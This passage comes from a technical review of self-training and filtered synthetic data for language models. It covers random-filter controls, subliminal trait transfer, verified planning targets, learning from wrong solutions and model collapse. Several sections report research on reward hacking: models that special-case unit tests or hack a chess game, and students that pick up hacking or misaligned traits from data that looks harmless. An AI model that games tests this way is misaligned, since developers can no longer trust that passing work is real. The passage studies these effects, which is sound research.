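Other replies change the training. In the arithmetic experiment, Wu and colleagues found that training with true rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but did not do the same for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen result shows that training can do more than make a model reproduce its best result from a few tries, but many of the crossovers needed more than 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* still makes the strongest claim, that a curriculum can get past the limit.

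The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that the standard training they tested mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. It doesn't support a general limit on learning from selected samples. Their experiments used particular training recipes on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and don't settle whether the trained models would eventually overtake the base model with more training. The ReST-EM experiments did not show the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

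### A random filter as the control

To test whether a filter works, a developer should train a second model with a filter that chooses at random. For each question, the random filter should keep as many texts as the real one kept, even if that is zero, so that both models train on the same mix of questions and the same number of targets.

In the pencil problem, the real filter kept forty solutions. A random filter that kept forty would keep about sixteen that end in the correct answer, 39, and twenty-four that don't. The model already produced right and wrong answers in those proportions, so a model that fit this data perfectly would still be 40% accurate. Any improvement in practice would have to come from something other than the selection, such as learning the answer format or training without the worked examples that were in the prompt when the model wrote the solutions.

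The filter's contribution is then the gain from true rewards minus the gain from random ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that difference is only 7.7 points, out of a total gain of 29.1 with true rewards. The estimate is approximate, because random rewards work more slowly and the difference depends on when training stops. It also requires several runs with different seeds, because results with random rewards vary so much. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. Few of the other self-training experiments described so far had a control comparable to ReST's run on unfiltered samples.

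The control can still mislead if the benchmark is contaminated, because a correctness filter may outperform a random one just by selecting more memorised solutions. The test questions should therefore be newer than the model's training data or freshly generated. The truncated-question test takes little compute, but it only detects questions that the model can reproduce word for word, so a low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

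A second model family is necessary because the size of the random-filter gain and the degree of contamination depend on how the model was pretrained. The main experiments on majority-vote training used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For that model, a large gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that majority votes are a good filter, since a random filter also produces a large gain.

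## Harmless-looking data from a biased producer: traits the filter does not remove

A correctness filter removes wrong answers, but every text that passes still comes from a particular model and prompt. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that this source can change the student even when nothing in the text looks wrong. In one, a model trained on lists of numbers came to prefer owls. In another, a model trained only on honest code cheated more often.

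### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the first effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning: the student acquires a trait of the producer from data that have nothing to do with the trait. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, here with cats as the example:

1. A system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) tells the producer that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
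2. The producer continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the rest, without the instructions about cats, and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

When GPT-4.1 was both producer and student, the student trained on the producer's numbers named the producer's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a producer with no favourite, named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written reasoning. In another experiment, the producer was misaligned, meaning here that it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed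 numbers with negative associations from the training data, but the student still produced harmful outputs.

Transfer largely failed when producer and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, so the numbers probably don't contain a coded reference to owls that any model could pick up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers within each response also destroyed the effect. The signal therefore can't just be how often each number appears.

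### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the base model matters. Let producer and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be a small change that training has made to the producer's weights. On any prompt, the producer's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

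s = α JᵀJΔ

where α is a small positive number. The part of this step that points along the producer's change is

s · Δ = α ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the producer overall, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ came from a gradient step towards liking owls, copying the producer's numbers also moves the student towards liking owls, unless Δ has no effect on the numbers.

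The guarantee covers the producer's change as a whole, not every behaviour that depends on it. Suppose a model has two weights, the producer's change is (3, −1), and the output on the training prompt is the sum of the weights. The producer's output is then 2 higher than the student's, so training raises both of the student's weights equally. The first weight moves towards the producer's and the second moves away, but the student still moves towards the producer overall because the producer's first weight changed more.

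If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs also reflects every other difference between the two models. The student's J is different too, so the product is no longer a square and the step could point in either direction.

The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the two directions need not stay aligned after the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a larger change in the producer gives a clearer signal at first but can leave less of the change recoverable over many steps.

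A small image-recognition experiment shows that the effect can survive longer training. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network that learns to classify handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that nobody trains. A second network with the same starting weights then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It can then classify digits, even though it was never shown a digit or a label.

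### Why reading the data does not help

The theorem does not depend on what the text means. The student matches small differences in the probabilities of ordinary numbers, which are very hard to see. Suppose a neutral model writes a 7 after a 4 in 10% of cases and the cat-loving producer does so in 11%. A reader would learn almost nothing from any one list. Over 10,000 lists of 30 digits each, with about 30,000 fours in total, the neutral model would write about 3,000 of these pairs and the biased one 3,300. That difference is nearly six standard errors, but an inspector would have to know how often the neutral model writes the pair to notice it, and even then could not tell from the extra sevens that the bias had to do with cats.

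Methods that use the models as well as the text may work better than those that use the text alone. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a way to identify and prevent trait transfer without harming task performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait from the changes to the student's weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits similar to the producer's, so a check for one trait could still miss a related one.

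### What the student learns from the numbers

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a few tokens at positions where producers with different traits would predict different continuations. When they left those tokens out of the loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation of how such tokens change a preference. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the cat prompt makes to the producer's activations and used it as a steering vector. Nearly all the transfer disappeared when they removed this component from the activations while the producer was writing. When they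 added it without any prompt about cats, the numbers the producer wrote still transmitted the preference.

The student's activations shifted in much the same direction during training. Reversing that shift removed more than half of the trait. The vector's effect on the untrained model also predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, including giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect, and the student did not acquire any of those preferences.

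A steering vector that gives a model a preference for an animal also changes which numbers the model chooses. A student with the same weights can reproduce these changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference. In another model, the same preference changes the choice of numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues applied OLMo's own vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a biased Qwen had written.

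### How fragile is the effect?

Transfer in open models depends heavily on the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the best rank differed between animals, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

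The experiments also varied the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's answers mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving producer. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. All training runs used rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with none | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
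| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference is strong when training and testing both use Qwen's prompt or both use ChatGPT's. When neither uses a prompt, the rate is only 16.0%, and it stays below 20% for every mismatched pair. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

Calling the transfer an artefact may be too dismissive. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that transfer was usually absent when all the weights could change freely, but they could produce it with either explicit penalties or LoRA, and more data strengthened it. A plausible reason is that a student with little freedom can't memorise thousands of number patterns, so the easiest way to fit them is to adopt the producer's overall shift. The role of the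 optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is also in dispute. Blank and colleagues got no transfer with plain gradient descent, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites other work in which transfer occurred with it. Cloud and colleagues got their strong GPT-4.1 results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

### Abilities and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex traits transfer. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. In another, they steered a model to cheat in a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game, and had it write number sequences.

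| Behaviour | Untrained model | Control student | Student | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| Tries to hack the chess game | 10.9% | 7.3% or less | 58.3% | 100% |

In the counting experiment, the control model was trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts, so the improvement must come from which model wrote the answers. Restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both the producer and the student raised the student's counting accuracy to 59.8%.

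Conditional behaviour also transferred. One producer was trained to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and it then wrote number sequences. A student trained on those sequences replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

All these students fell well short of their producers, and the results were sensitive to the setup. In the chess and French experiments, the student learned from the producer's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than sampled text. In a fourth task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the predictions of students trained on probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, while students trained on sampled text learned the answer format but explained none of the variation.

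### Honest code written under a cheating prompt

In subliminal learning, the text is unrelated to the trait. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tests a case closer to self-training, where the text is about the task itself and the filter removes every bad outcome.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only those that another model judged honest. They also checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by code.

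They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the encouraging prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before training, even though no training example contained a hack. A control model, trained on its own honest answers with the encouraging prompt left in place, hacked less often than before training.

The reasoning traces are the likely cause. Half of them mention the test cases, 32% include a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identify one as wrong. In one example, a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considers working around the mistake, then writes correct code. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on such traces strengthens the habit of thinking about hacks, and that this can outweigh the effect of the honest solutions at the end.

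Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a model's answers start by considering a hack. Half of those end in a hack, as do 2% of the others, so the model hacks 6.8% of the time. If training raises the share of answers that start by considering a hack to 32% and changes nothing else, the model hacks 17.4% of the time. Even if training also halves the chance of a hack in both groups, the rate is 8.7%, still higher than before training. A perfect fit to the training data would eliminate hacking, but 146 examples are unlikely to produce one.

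The researchers tested whether the effect was subliminal by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o hacked more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, did so less often. But every model hacked more than a copy trained on the same answers with the encouraging prompt included. The effect is not purely subliminal, because it crossed between base models, but it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so part of it may be subliminal.

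The experiment did not include training on the code without the reasoning, so it does not show whether the code alone can transmit the habit. The researchers also state that removing the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter on the post pointed out that this comparison is uneven, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking and could have taught the model to hack only when told to. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it, and say it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

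The filter checked only for special-casing, so "honest" examples can also be incorrect. One of ten published examples should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but its code returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already sorted.

The same prompt swap can work in the other direction. In later research on "recontextualization", Azarbal and others generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers with a more permissive prompt, so that good behaviour carries over to prompts that allow misbehaviour.

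### Text that helps only some students

Compatibility between producer and student can also affect whether training helps. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had base models write text without a prompt, starting from only the start-of-document marker, and did not filter it for correctness. They then trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens from each of four producers.

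The student's own text helped most, improving reasoning, mathematics and code, though some of the gains faded as training continued. Text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B helped second most. Qwen3-8B is more capable but was trained with a different recipe, and its text helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. A LLaMA student gained no more from Qwen's text than from LLaMA's own, so Qwen's text isn't simply better.

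Obvious properties of the text did not explain the ranking. Samples that resembled GSM8K questions and samples that didn't produced almost identical gains on GSM8K. The probability of the text did not predict its value either. Text from Qwen and text from LLaMA had almost the same average log-probability under the Qwen student, about −9.1 and −9.0 per token, but only the Qwen text improved the student's reasoning. At that level, a typical token has a probability of less than 1 in 8,000, so much of the text must have been close to gibberish.

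The gains should be interpreted cautiously. The Qwen student improved broadly, but the LLaMA student improved only on comprehension tests. Qwen models in *Spurious Rewards* similarly responded to rewards that had little effect on other models. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that compatible text brings out abilities the student already has, but they describe compatibility as a hypothesis because they did not measure the direction of the updates.

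### One mechanism or two?

As in subliminal learning, the effect in these results depends on the relation between producer and student, and only a little on the meaning of the text. Both probably follow the general principle that a text changes a model in a direction that depends on the model's own weights.

But the theorem about shared starting points can't explain why a model benefits from its own text. There the producer has not changed, so Δ is zero and the student has nothing to acquire. More generally, if a model trains on fresh, unfiltered samples of its own, the average update is zero:

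Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The gains must come from departures from this ideal, such as a sampling temperature that makes the text more random, or 40 passes over the same sample. Two other facts support this. Alemohammad and colleagues trained all the weights, and subliminal learning usually disappears in open models trained that way. The student is also a fourteenth the size of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two can't share starting weights, yet Qwen2.5-7B's text came second.

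Subliminal learning and self-training on unprompted text therefore seem more likely to have different mechanisms than a shared one. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a change that the producer has undergone, whereas a self-trained student seems to express more of the traits it already has. Measuring the update directions in both experiments would test this better than comparing their results.

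### What follows for self-training

In self-training, the producer and student share a base model by design, whereas researchers studying subliminal learning have to arrange this. The prompt format is also usually the same in training and in use, and Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer under that condition.

The risk depends on how the producer differs from the student. If both have the same weights and prompt, the producer has no extra trait to pass on, and only the filtering changes the student. They differ when developers remove part of the producer's prompt before training the student, as in Constitutional AI or STaR's rationalization, or when the producer has trained further than the student. Even when STaR and ReST-EM restart from the pretrained model, the fine-tuned producer's traits could return through its text. On-policy self-distillation trains the student on the probabilities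 of a copy that sees a worked solution. In several of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, probabilities transmitted traits more than sampled text did.

The letter-counting result also makes gains harder to interpret. If the producer has learned something elsewhere, for example through reinforcement learning, the student may learn part of it from targets on another subject. A control with a random filter would not reveal this, because its targets come from the same producer. A developer would need a second control, trained on the original base model's answers to the same prompts.

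The danger may be smaller in ordinary self-training than in these experiments. Researchers deliberately gave the experimental producers strong traits, whereas a self-training producer may differ only slightly from its student. Training all the weights also seems to weaken the effect greatly. In the main number experiments, every target came from the biased producer, while real training sets often include text from people and other models. In the one-step calculation, if a tenth of the targets come from a biased producer and the rest from the unmodified student, the student moves towards the producer in the same direction but only a tenth as far. Human text adds its own updates, which could outweigh this small shift or leave it to accumulate over many steps.

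## A planning experiment that records where each target came from

The six origin types come from an August 2026 preprint by Salas, an independent researcher, who recorded the origin of every target in a planning experiment. Salas also compared three filters on the same set of plans to see whether better-checked targets train better models.

### What the record contains

Each record has five parts:

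- the contract, meaning the problem and the rules a valid plan must follow
- the output, which is the plan the model wrote
- the verifier's result, with any checks that failed
- the origin, which includes the model, its version and the mode it ran in
- the gate, a condition set in advance that the experiment had to meet before its next step

For example, one gate allowed training only if the model had written at least 16 different valid plans. Another required at least eight problems that the model had solved only after failing on the first attempt, because those are the problems where training could make it more reliable. The records also include failed attempts.

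The task was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner moves one block at a time until the stacks match a goal. In this version, something changes partway through a plan, and the model has to write a new plan from there. The puzzles came from PlanBench, a public benchmark. VAL, a program written by other researchers, checked the plans. Salas generated 32 cases for collecting targets and 80 for testing, all with five or six blocks. The solutions used to confirm that the cases were solvable never appeared in a prompt or a target.

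### From one valid plan to 57

Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode on, had up to eight attempts at each of the 32 cases. VAL accepted a plan for 24 of them, 13 on the first attempt. Salas then trained the same model, with thinking off, on the first accepted plan for each of those 24 cases. The training used LoRA and took about a minute.

| Qwen3-14B on 80 test cases | Well-formed plans | Valid plans | Average time per case |
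|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 71 | 1 | 0.6 s |
| Thinking on | 77 | 30 | 66 s |
| Trained, thinking off | 80 | 57 | 1.2 s |

Formatting explains little of this gain. The untrained model wrote a badly formed plan in only nine cases, so better formatting could have added at most nine valid plans, and training added 56. Length may explain more, since the untrained model wrote about 22 tokens per case and the trained one about 37. Many of the untrained model's plans may have stopped too soon, though a longer plan would still need the right moves to be valid.

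Salas did not plan the comparison between 57 and 30 in advance, and does not claim that the trained model is a better planner in general. The result is roughly what filtered self-training should produce. While collecting targets, the thinking model solved 41% of cases on its first attempt and 75% within eight attempts. The trained model solved 71% of the test cases in one attempt, about as many as the thinking model had solved within eight.

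In an earlier trial, the model with thinking off solved none of 24 cases in eight attempts at each, so it could not have supplied its own targets. The thinking mode was therefore essential, which makes the experiment a case of self-distillation.

Salas repeated the training with eight new random seeds and tested each model three times. The number of valid plans ranged from 45 to 70, while the untrained model produced one every time, so the gain didn't come from a lucky training run. But all eight runs used the same 24 targets and 80 test cases, so they don't show how well another set of targets would work.

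### A different producer supports a different claim

In a parallel experiment, a separate model, Phi-4-reasoning, wrote the plans and Phi-4 trained on them. VAL again accepted plans for 24 of the 32 cases. On the test cases, Phi-4 went from 2 valid plans to 51, while Phi-4-reasoning produced 30.

Formatting mattered more in this experiment. Phi-4 wrote well-formed plans for 35 cases before training and for all 80 afterwards. Only two of the 35 were valid, so perfect formatting alone would have produced about five valid plans. Formatting does help explain why the student beat its teacher, Phi-4-reasoning, which produced only 41 well-formed plans. Of those, 73% were valid, compared with 64% of the student's.

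The two experiments used different models but the same cases and verifier, with 24 targets each and similar gains. Phi-4-reasoning had gone through separate training, so its plans may have given Phi-4 abilities it lacked. Salas therefore classes the Phi result as distillation from a stronger teacher and only the Qwen result as self-training. The origin field lets readers make this distinction.

The origin of training targets can change how a gain should be interpreted without changing its size. In an earlier experiment, Qwen repaired faulty work schedules. It repaired 21 of 48 new schedules after training on 16 it had written itself, and 23 after training on 16 that a program had constructed. That difference is too small to detect with 48 cases.

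The record shows that Qwen wrote its own targets, but not how Qwen's developers had taught it to reason. It also identifies each prompt by a fingerprint. A reader can use the fingerprint to confirm that a published prompt is the one the model saw, but would need the prompt itself to look for a hidden hint.

Keeping the outputs proved useful when VAL failed to start during one evaluation because a file was missing. The scoring code counted these failures as invalid plans. Salas withdrew the results and rescored the saved outputs.

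### Three filters on the same plans

The 24 cases Qwen had solved had 52 well-formed plans in total, with exactly one valid plan per case. Salas used three filters, each of which chose one plan per case. The first, VAL, chose the valid plan. The second, Qwen with thinking on, chose without seeing VAL's verdicts. The third checked only the format and took the first plan in a shuffled list, much like the random filter proposed as a control for *Spurious Rewards*.

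The filters could differ in only 11 of the 24 cases, because the other 13 had only one plan. Qwen's own choices differed from VAL's in four cases, and the format filter's choices differed from VAL's in nine. The set also excluded the eight cases for which VAL had accepted no plan, which helped all three filters.

The trained models attempted 160 new cases:

| Plans chosen by | Valid targets | Valid plans, first seed | Average, eight new seeds | Range, eight new seeds |
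|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 of 24 | 102 (64%) | 39% | 25–60% |
| Qwen itself | 20 of 24 | 69 (43%) | 36% | 25–52% |
| Format only | 15 of 24 | 55 (34%) | 27% | 21–34% |

With the first seed, VAL's advantage over Qwen's own choices had a p-value of about 0.000002. This p-value accounts for chance in which test cases a model solves, but not in the training run. With the new seeds, VAL's targets did worse than Qwen's choices in two of the eight runs. None of these runs matched the 64% that VAL's targets had reached with the first seed.

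The test cases also seem to matter. The same 24 VAL-approved plans led to an average of 73% in the earlier set of eight seeds, which was tested on the other 80 cases. Results vary too little between seeds within each set to explain the drop from 73% to 39%, and the cause is unclear.

### The sign-flip test

Salas tested each advantage across seeds with a sign-flip test. If two filters were equally good, each seed's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The eight differences would then have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

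When all eight differences have the same sign, only two of the 256 sign combinations, all plus and all minus, give a total that large. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with eight seeds is therefore 2/256, or 0.0078. The main experiment reached this value because every trained model beat the untrained one.

For VAL against the format filter, the differences in valid plans over three tests per seed were

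+88, −23, +159, −29, +116, +3, +39, +96

The differences total +449, and their absolute values add up to 553. A combination of signs can therefore total at least 449 only if the differences made negative add up to 52 or less in absolute value. Nine combinations meet this condition, and reversing all their signs gives nine more that are equally extreme, so the p-value is 18/256 = 0.0703. The preregistered rule required a p-value below 0.05 and a clear advantage in at least six seeds, but only four seeds showed one. In the comparison with Qwen's own choices, 94 of the 256 combinations were at least as extreme, for a p-value of 0.3672.

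As Salas says, these results do not show that the filters are equally good or that invalid targets are harmless. A rough 95% confidence interval from the eight differences puts VAL's advantage over Qwen's own choices between −5 and +11 percentage points, and its advantage over the format filter between about 0 and +24. The record proves that every target in VAL's set was valid, but the experiment does not establish how much that validity improves the trained model.

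### A larger test on programs

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied target quality more widely. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to introductory programming problems, along with a fixed set of reference solutions. Each training set had 1,300 model-written solutions to the same problems, and the sets differed only in the share of those solutions that passed every unit test. The table shows the average gain on 470 new problems over 23 seeds.

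| Share of correct targets | Gain (points) | Gain if proportional to that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct targets, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing from incorrect programs and that they mainly took the place of correct ones. A separate comparison supports this. Correct programs raised accuracy by 5.2 points, programs that passed at least half but not all of the tests raised it by 2.1, and programs selected only for valid syntax and at least one failed test left it unchanged.

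Zhou and colleagues also found that discarding three quarters of each problem's correct solutions had no measurable effect, as long as the number of targets stayed the same. Replacing a quarter of the targets with incorrect programs lowered performance by 1.6 points. When there are enough samples, a filter that is too strict therefore does less harm than one that is too lenient.

If the same proportional rule held in Blocksworld, Qwen's own choices would have led to an average of about 33% and the format filter's to about 25%. The actual averages were 36% and 27%. This is only a rough check because the tasks are so different, but it suggests Salas's experiment was too small to detect a real advantage. If VAL's true advantage over Qwen's own choices were six points, a study would need about 20 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting it.

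### Filtered and unfiltered samples

Filtering also helped in a study on the same kind of puzzle. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, had Qwen3 4B attempt 1,000 Blocksworld tasks and trained it on its own answers. One round of training raised the number of tasks solved from 52 to 110 when a plan checker filtered the answers, and to 71 without filtering. The model was tested on the same tasks, so it could have repeated plans it had trained on, but those covered only about 52 of the 110.

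The results for programming are mixed. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) found that Qwen3-4B did worse on two sets of programming problems after training on its own unfiltered solutions, but improved after training on solutions that had passed its own repeated checks. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, however, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved six models by training them on unchecked samples. They chose the sampling temperature and excluded improbable tokens, which changed the training data without checking whether the programs worked.

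*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 samples each, one on correct samples, one on incorrect samples and one on randomly chosen samples. After training, all three solved fewer problems with a single attempt than before. The version trained on correct samples had the smallest drop, and it improved notably when allowed five or ten attempts.

Removing failures can also do little harm even when it doesn't help much. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained a model on a teacher's attempts at command-line tasks. Keeping only successful attempts changed the score from 56.0 to 56.4 on one set and from 53.2 to 55.4 on a harder one, where it also halved the amount of data. The first difference is well within the reported variation of two to three points, and the second is about as large as that variation.

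### Wrong answers that still teach

Several experiments on mathematical reasoning found that wrong targets work almost as well as right ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then separated the 22,222 correct solutions from the 25,778 incorrect ones. Models trained only on the incorrect solutions gained 94.7% as much as models trained on the correct ones. After training only on incorrect solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the same problems it had trained on.

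Yu and colleagues conclude that the students were mainly learning to reason in organised steps. That seems plausible, but the two sets contained different mixes of problems. Incorrect solutions come more often from hard problems, which may be more useful for training, and this could hide some of the harm from the errors.

The gap was somewhat larger in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter student on a smaller model's reasoning. The student scored 53.5% after training on correct solutions, 50.3% after training on incorrect ones, and 50.0% after training on all of them.

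The type of task matters too. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on solutions by the larger Gemma-2-27B-IT:

| Task | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 38% | 40% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 23% | 19% |
| MBPP, short programs | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown, reaching a number by arithmetic | 36% | 16% |

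A long mathematical solution with one slip can still contain many sound steps. Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six of ten incorrect solutions sampled from the larger model, while four of ten solutions with correct answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning, so the two sets were less different than you would expect from their labels. When they instead trained on thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% to 18% with a quarter of the targets flawed, and to 8% with all of them flawed.

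By contrast, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) studied question answering and found that models trained on wrong intermediate steps followed by right answers scored highest on final answers in the main comparison. They did worse on the intermediate steps.

The origin of the targets may explain part of the difference between these results and those of Zhou and colleagues. The students in the mathematical reasoning experiments learned mostly from another model, so even a wrong solution could show them an approach they had not yet learned. In Zhou's experiment, the student was trained on its own incorrect programs, which were like those it could already produce. Salas's experiment lies in between, because the same model wrote the targets, but after reasoning first. A direct test would compare training a student on its own incorrect solutions with training it on a stronger teacher's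 incorrect solutions to the same problems. If the student learned more from the teacher's mistakes, developers would need to know where their targets came from to judge how much harm a lenient filter does.

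## Repeated rounds: when self-training degrades a model despite a filter

Most of the gains described so far came from one or a few rounds of training. A model trained repeatedly on its own text, with no new outside data, tends to produce less varied text and often becomes less capable. This is called model collapse, and filters don't always prevent it.

### Why repeated fitting loses variety

The simplest case involves no language. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from the fit, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fit comes out slightly too narrow:

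E[fitted variance] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^t σ². With n = 100, it falls by 1% a round and reaches 37% of σ² after 100 rounds.

A few runs keep a large variance and pull the average up, but the median run ends at about 13% of the original variance. Rare values disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 37% of the original and the centre hasn't moved, values more than two original standard deviations from the centre make up about 0.1% of the samples, down from 4.6%. The next hundred numbers will probably include none of them, and the next fit uses only those numbers.

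Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) recounts their finding that repeated training on model-written data makes the output less varied and gradually removes rare patterns.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing the old data away. According to Mitchell, they proved that the error stays bounded if each round adds its new data to all the earlier data, including the original human data, and they confirmed this in experiments. The normal distribution shows why. If the k-th fit uses all k batches so far, it multiplies the expected variance by

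1 − 1/(nk²)

With n = 100, the product of these factors never falls below 98%, however many rounds follow. Part of the benefit comes from having more data. Drawing kn new numbers in round k and discarding the old ones would leave 95% of the variance after 100 rounds, though it would still approach zero. Mixing in a constant share of real data also keeps the variance from approaching zero here. If five of every hundred numbers are fresh draws from the original distribution, the expected variance stays at about 91% indefinitely.

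### Five rounds on code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested whether filters can stop the decline in models that write programs. In each of five rounds, a model writes programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selects 5,000 of them, and the model trains on those for 3,000 steps before writing the next batch. The four filters were:

- **Compilation:** keep a program if Python can compile it.
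- **Quality:** keep a program if it has at least 50 tokens and doesn't repeat itself too much.
- **Perplexity:** of 20,000 programs, keep the quarter to which the model gives the lowest perplexity.
- **The model's own verdict:** of 20,000 programs, keep the quarter for which the model most favours the label "good" over "bad".

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks with unit tests.

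| Model and test | Before | No filter | Compilation | Quality | Perplexity | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
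| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

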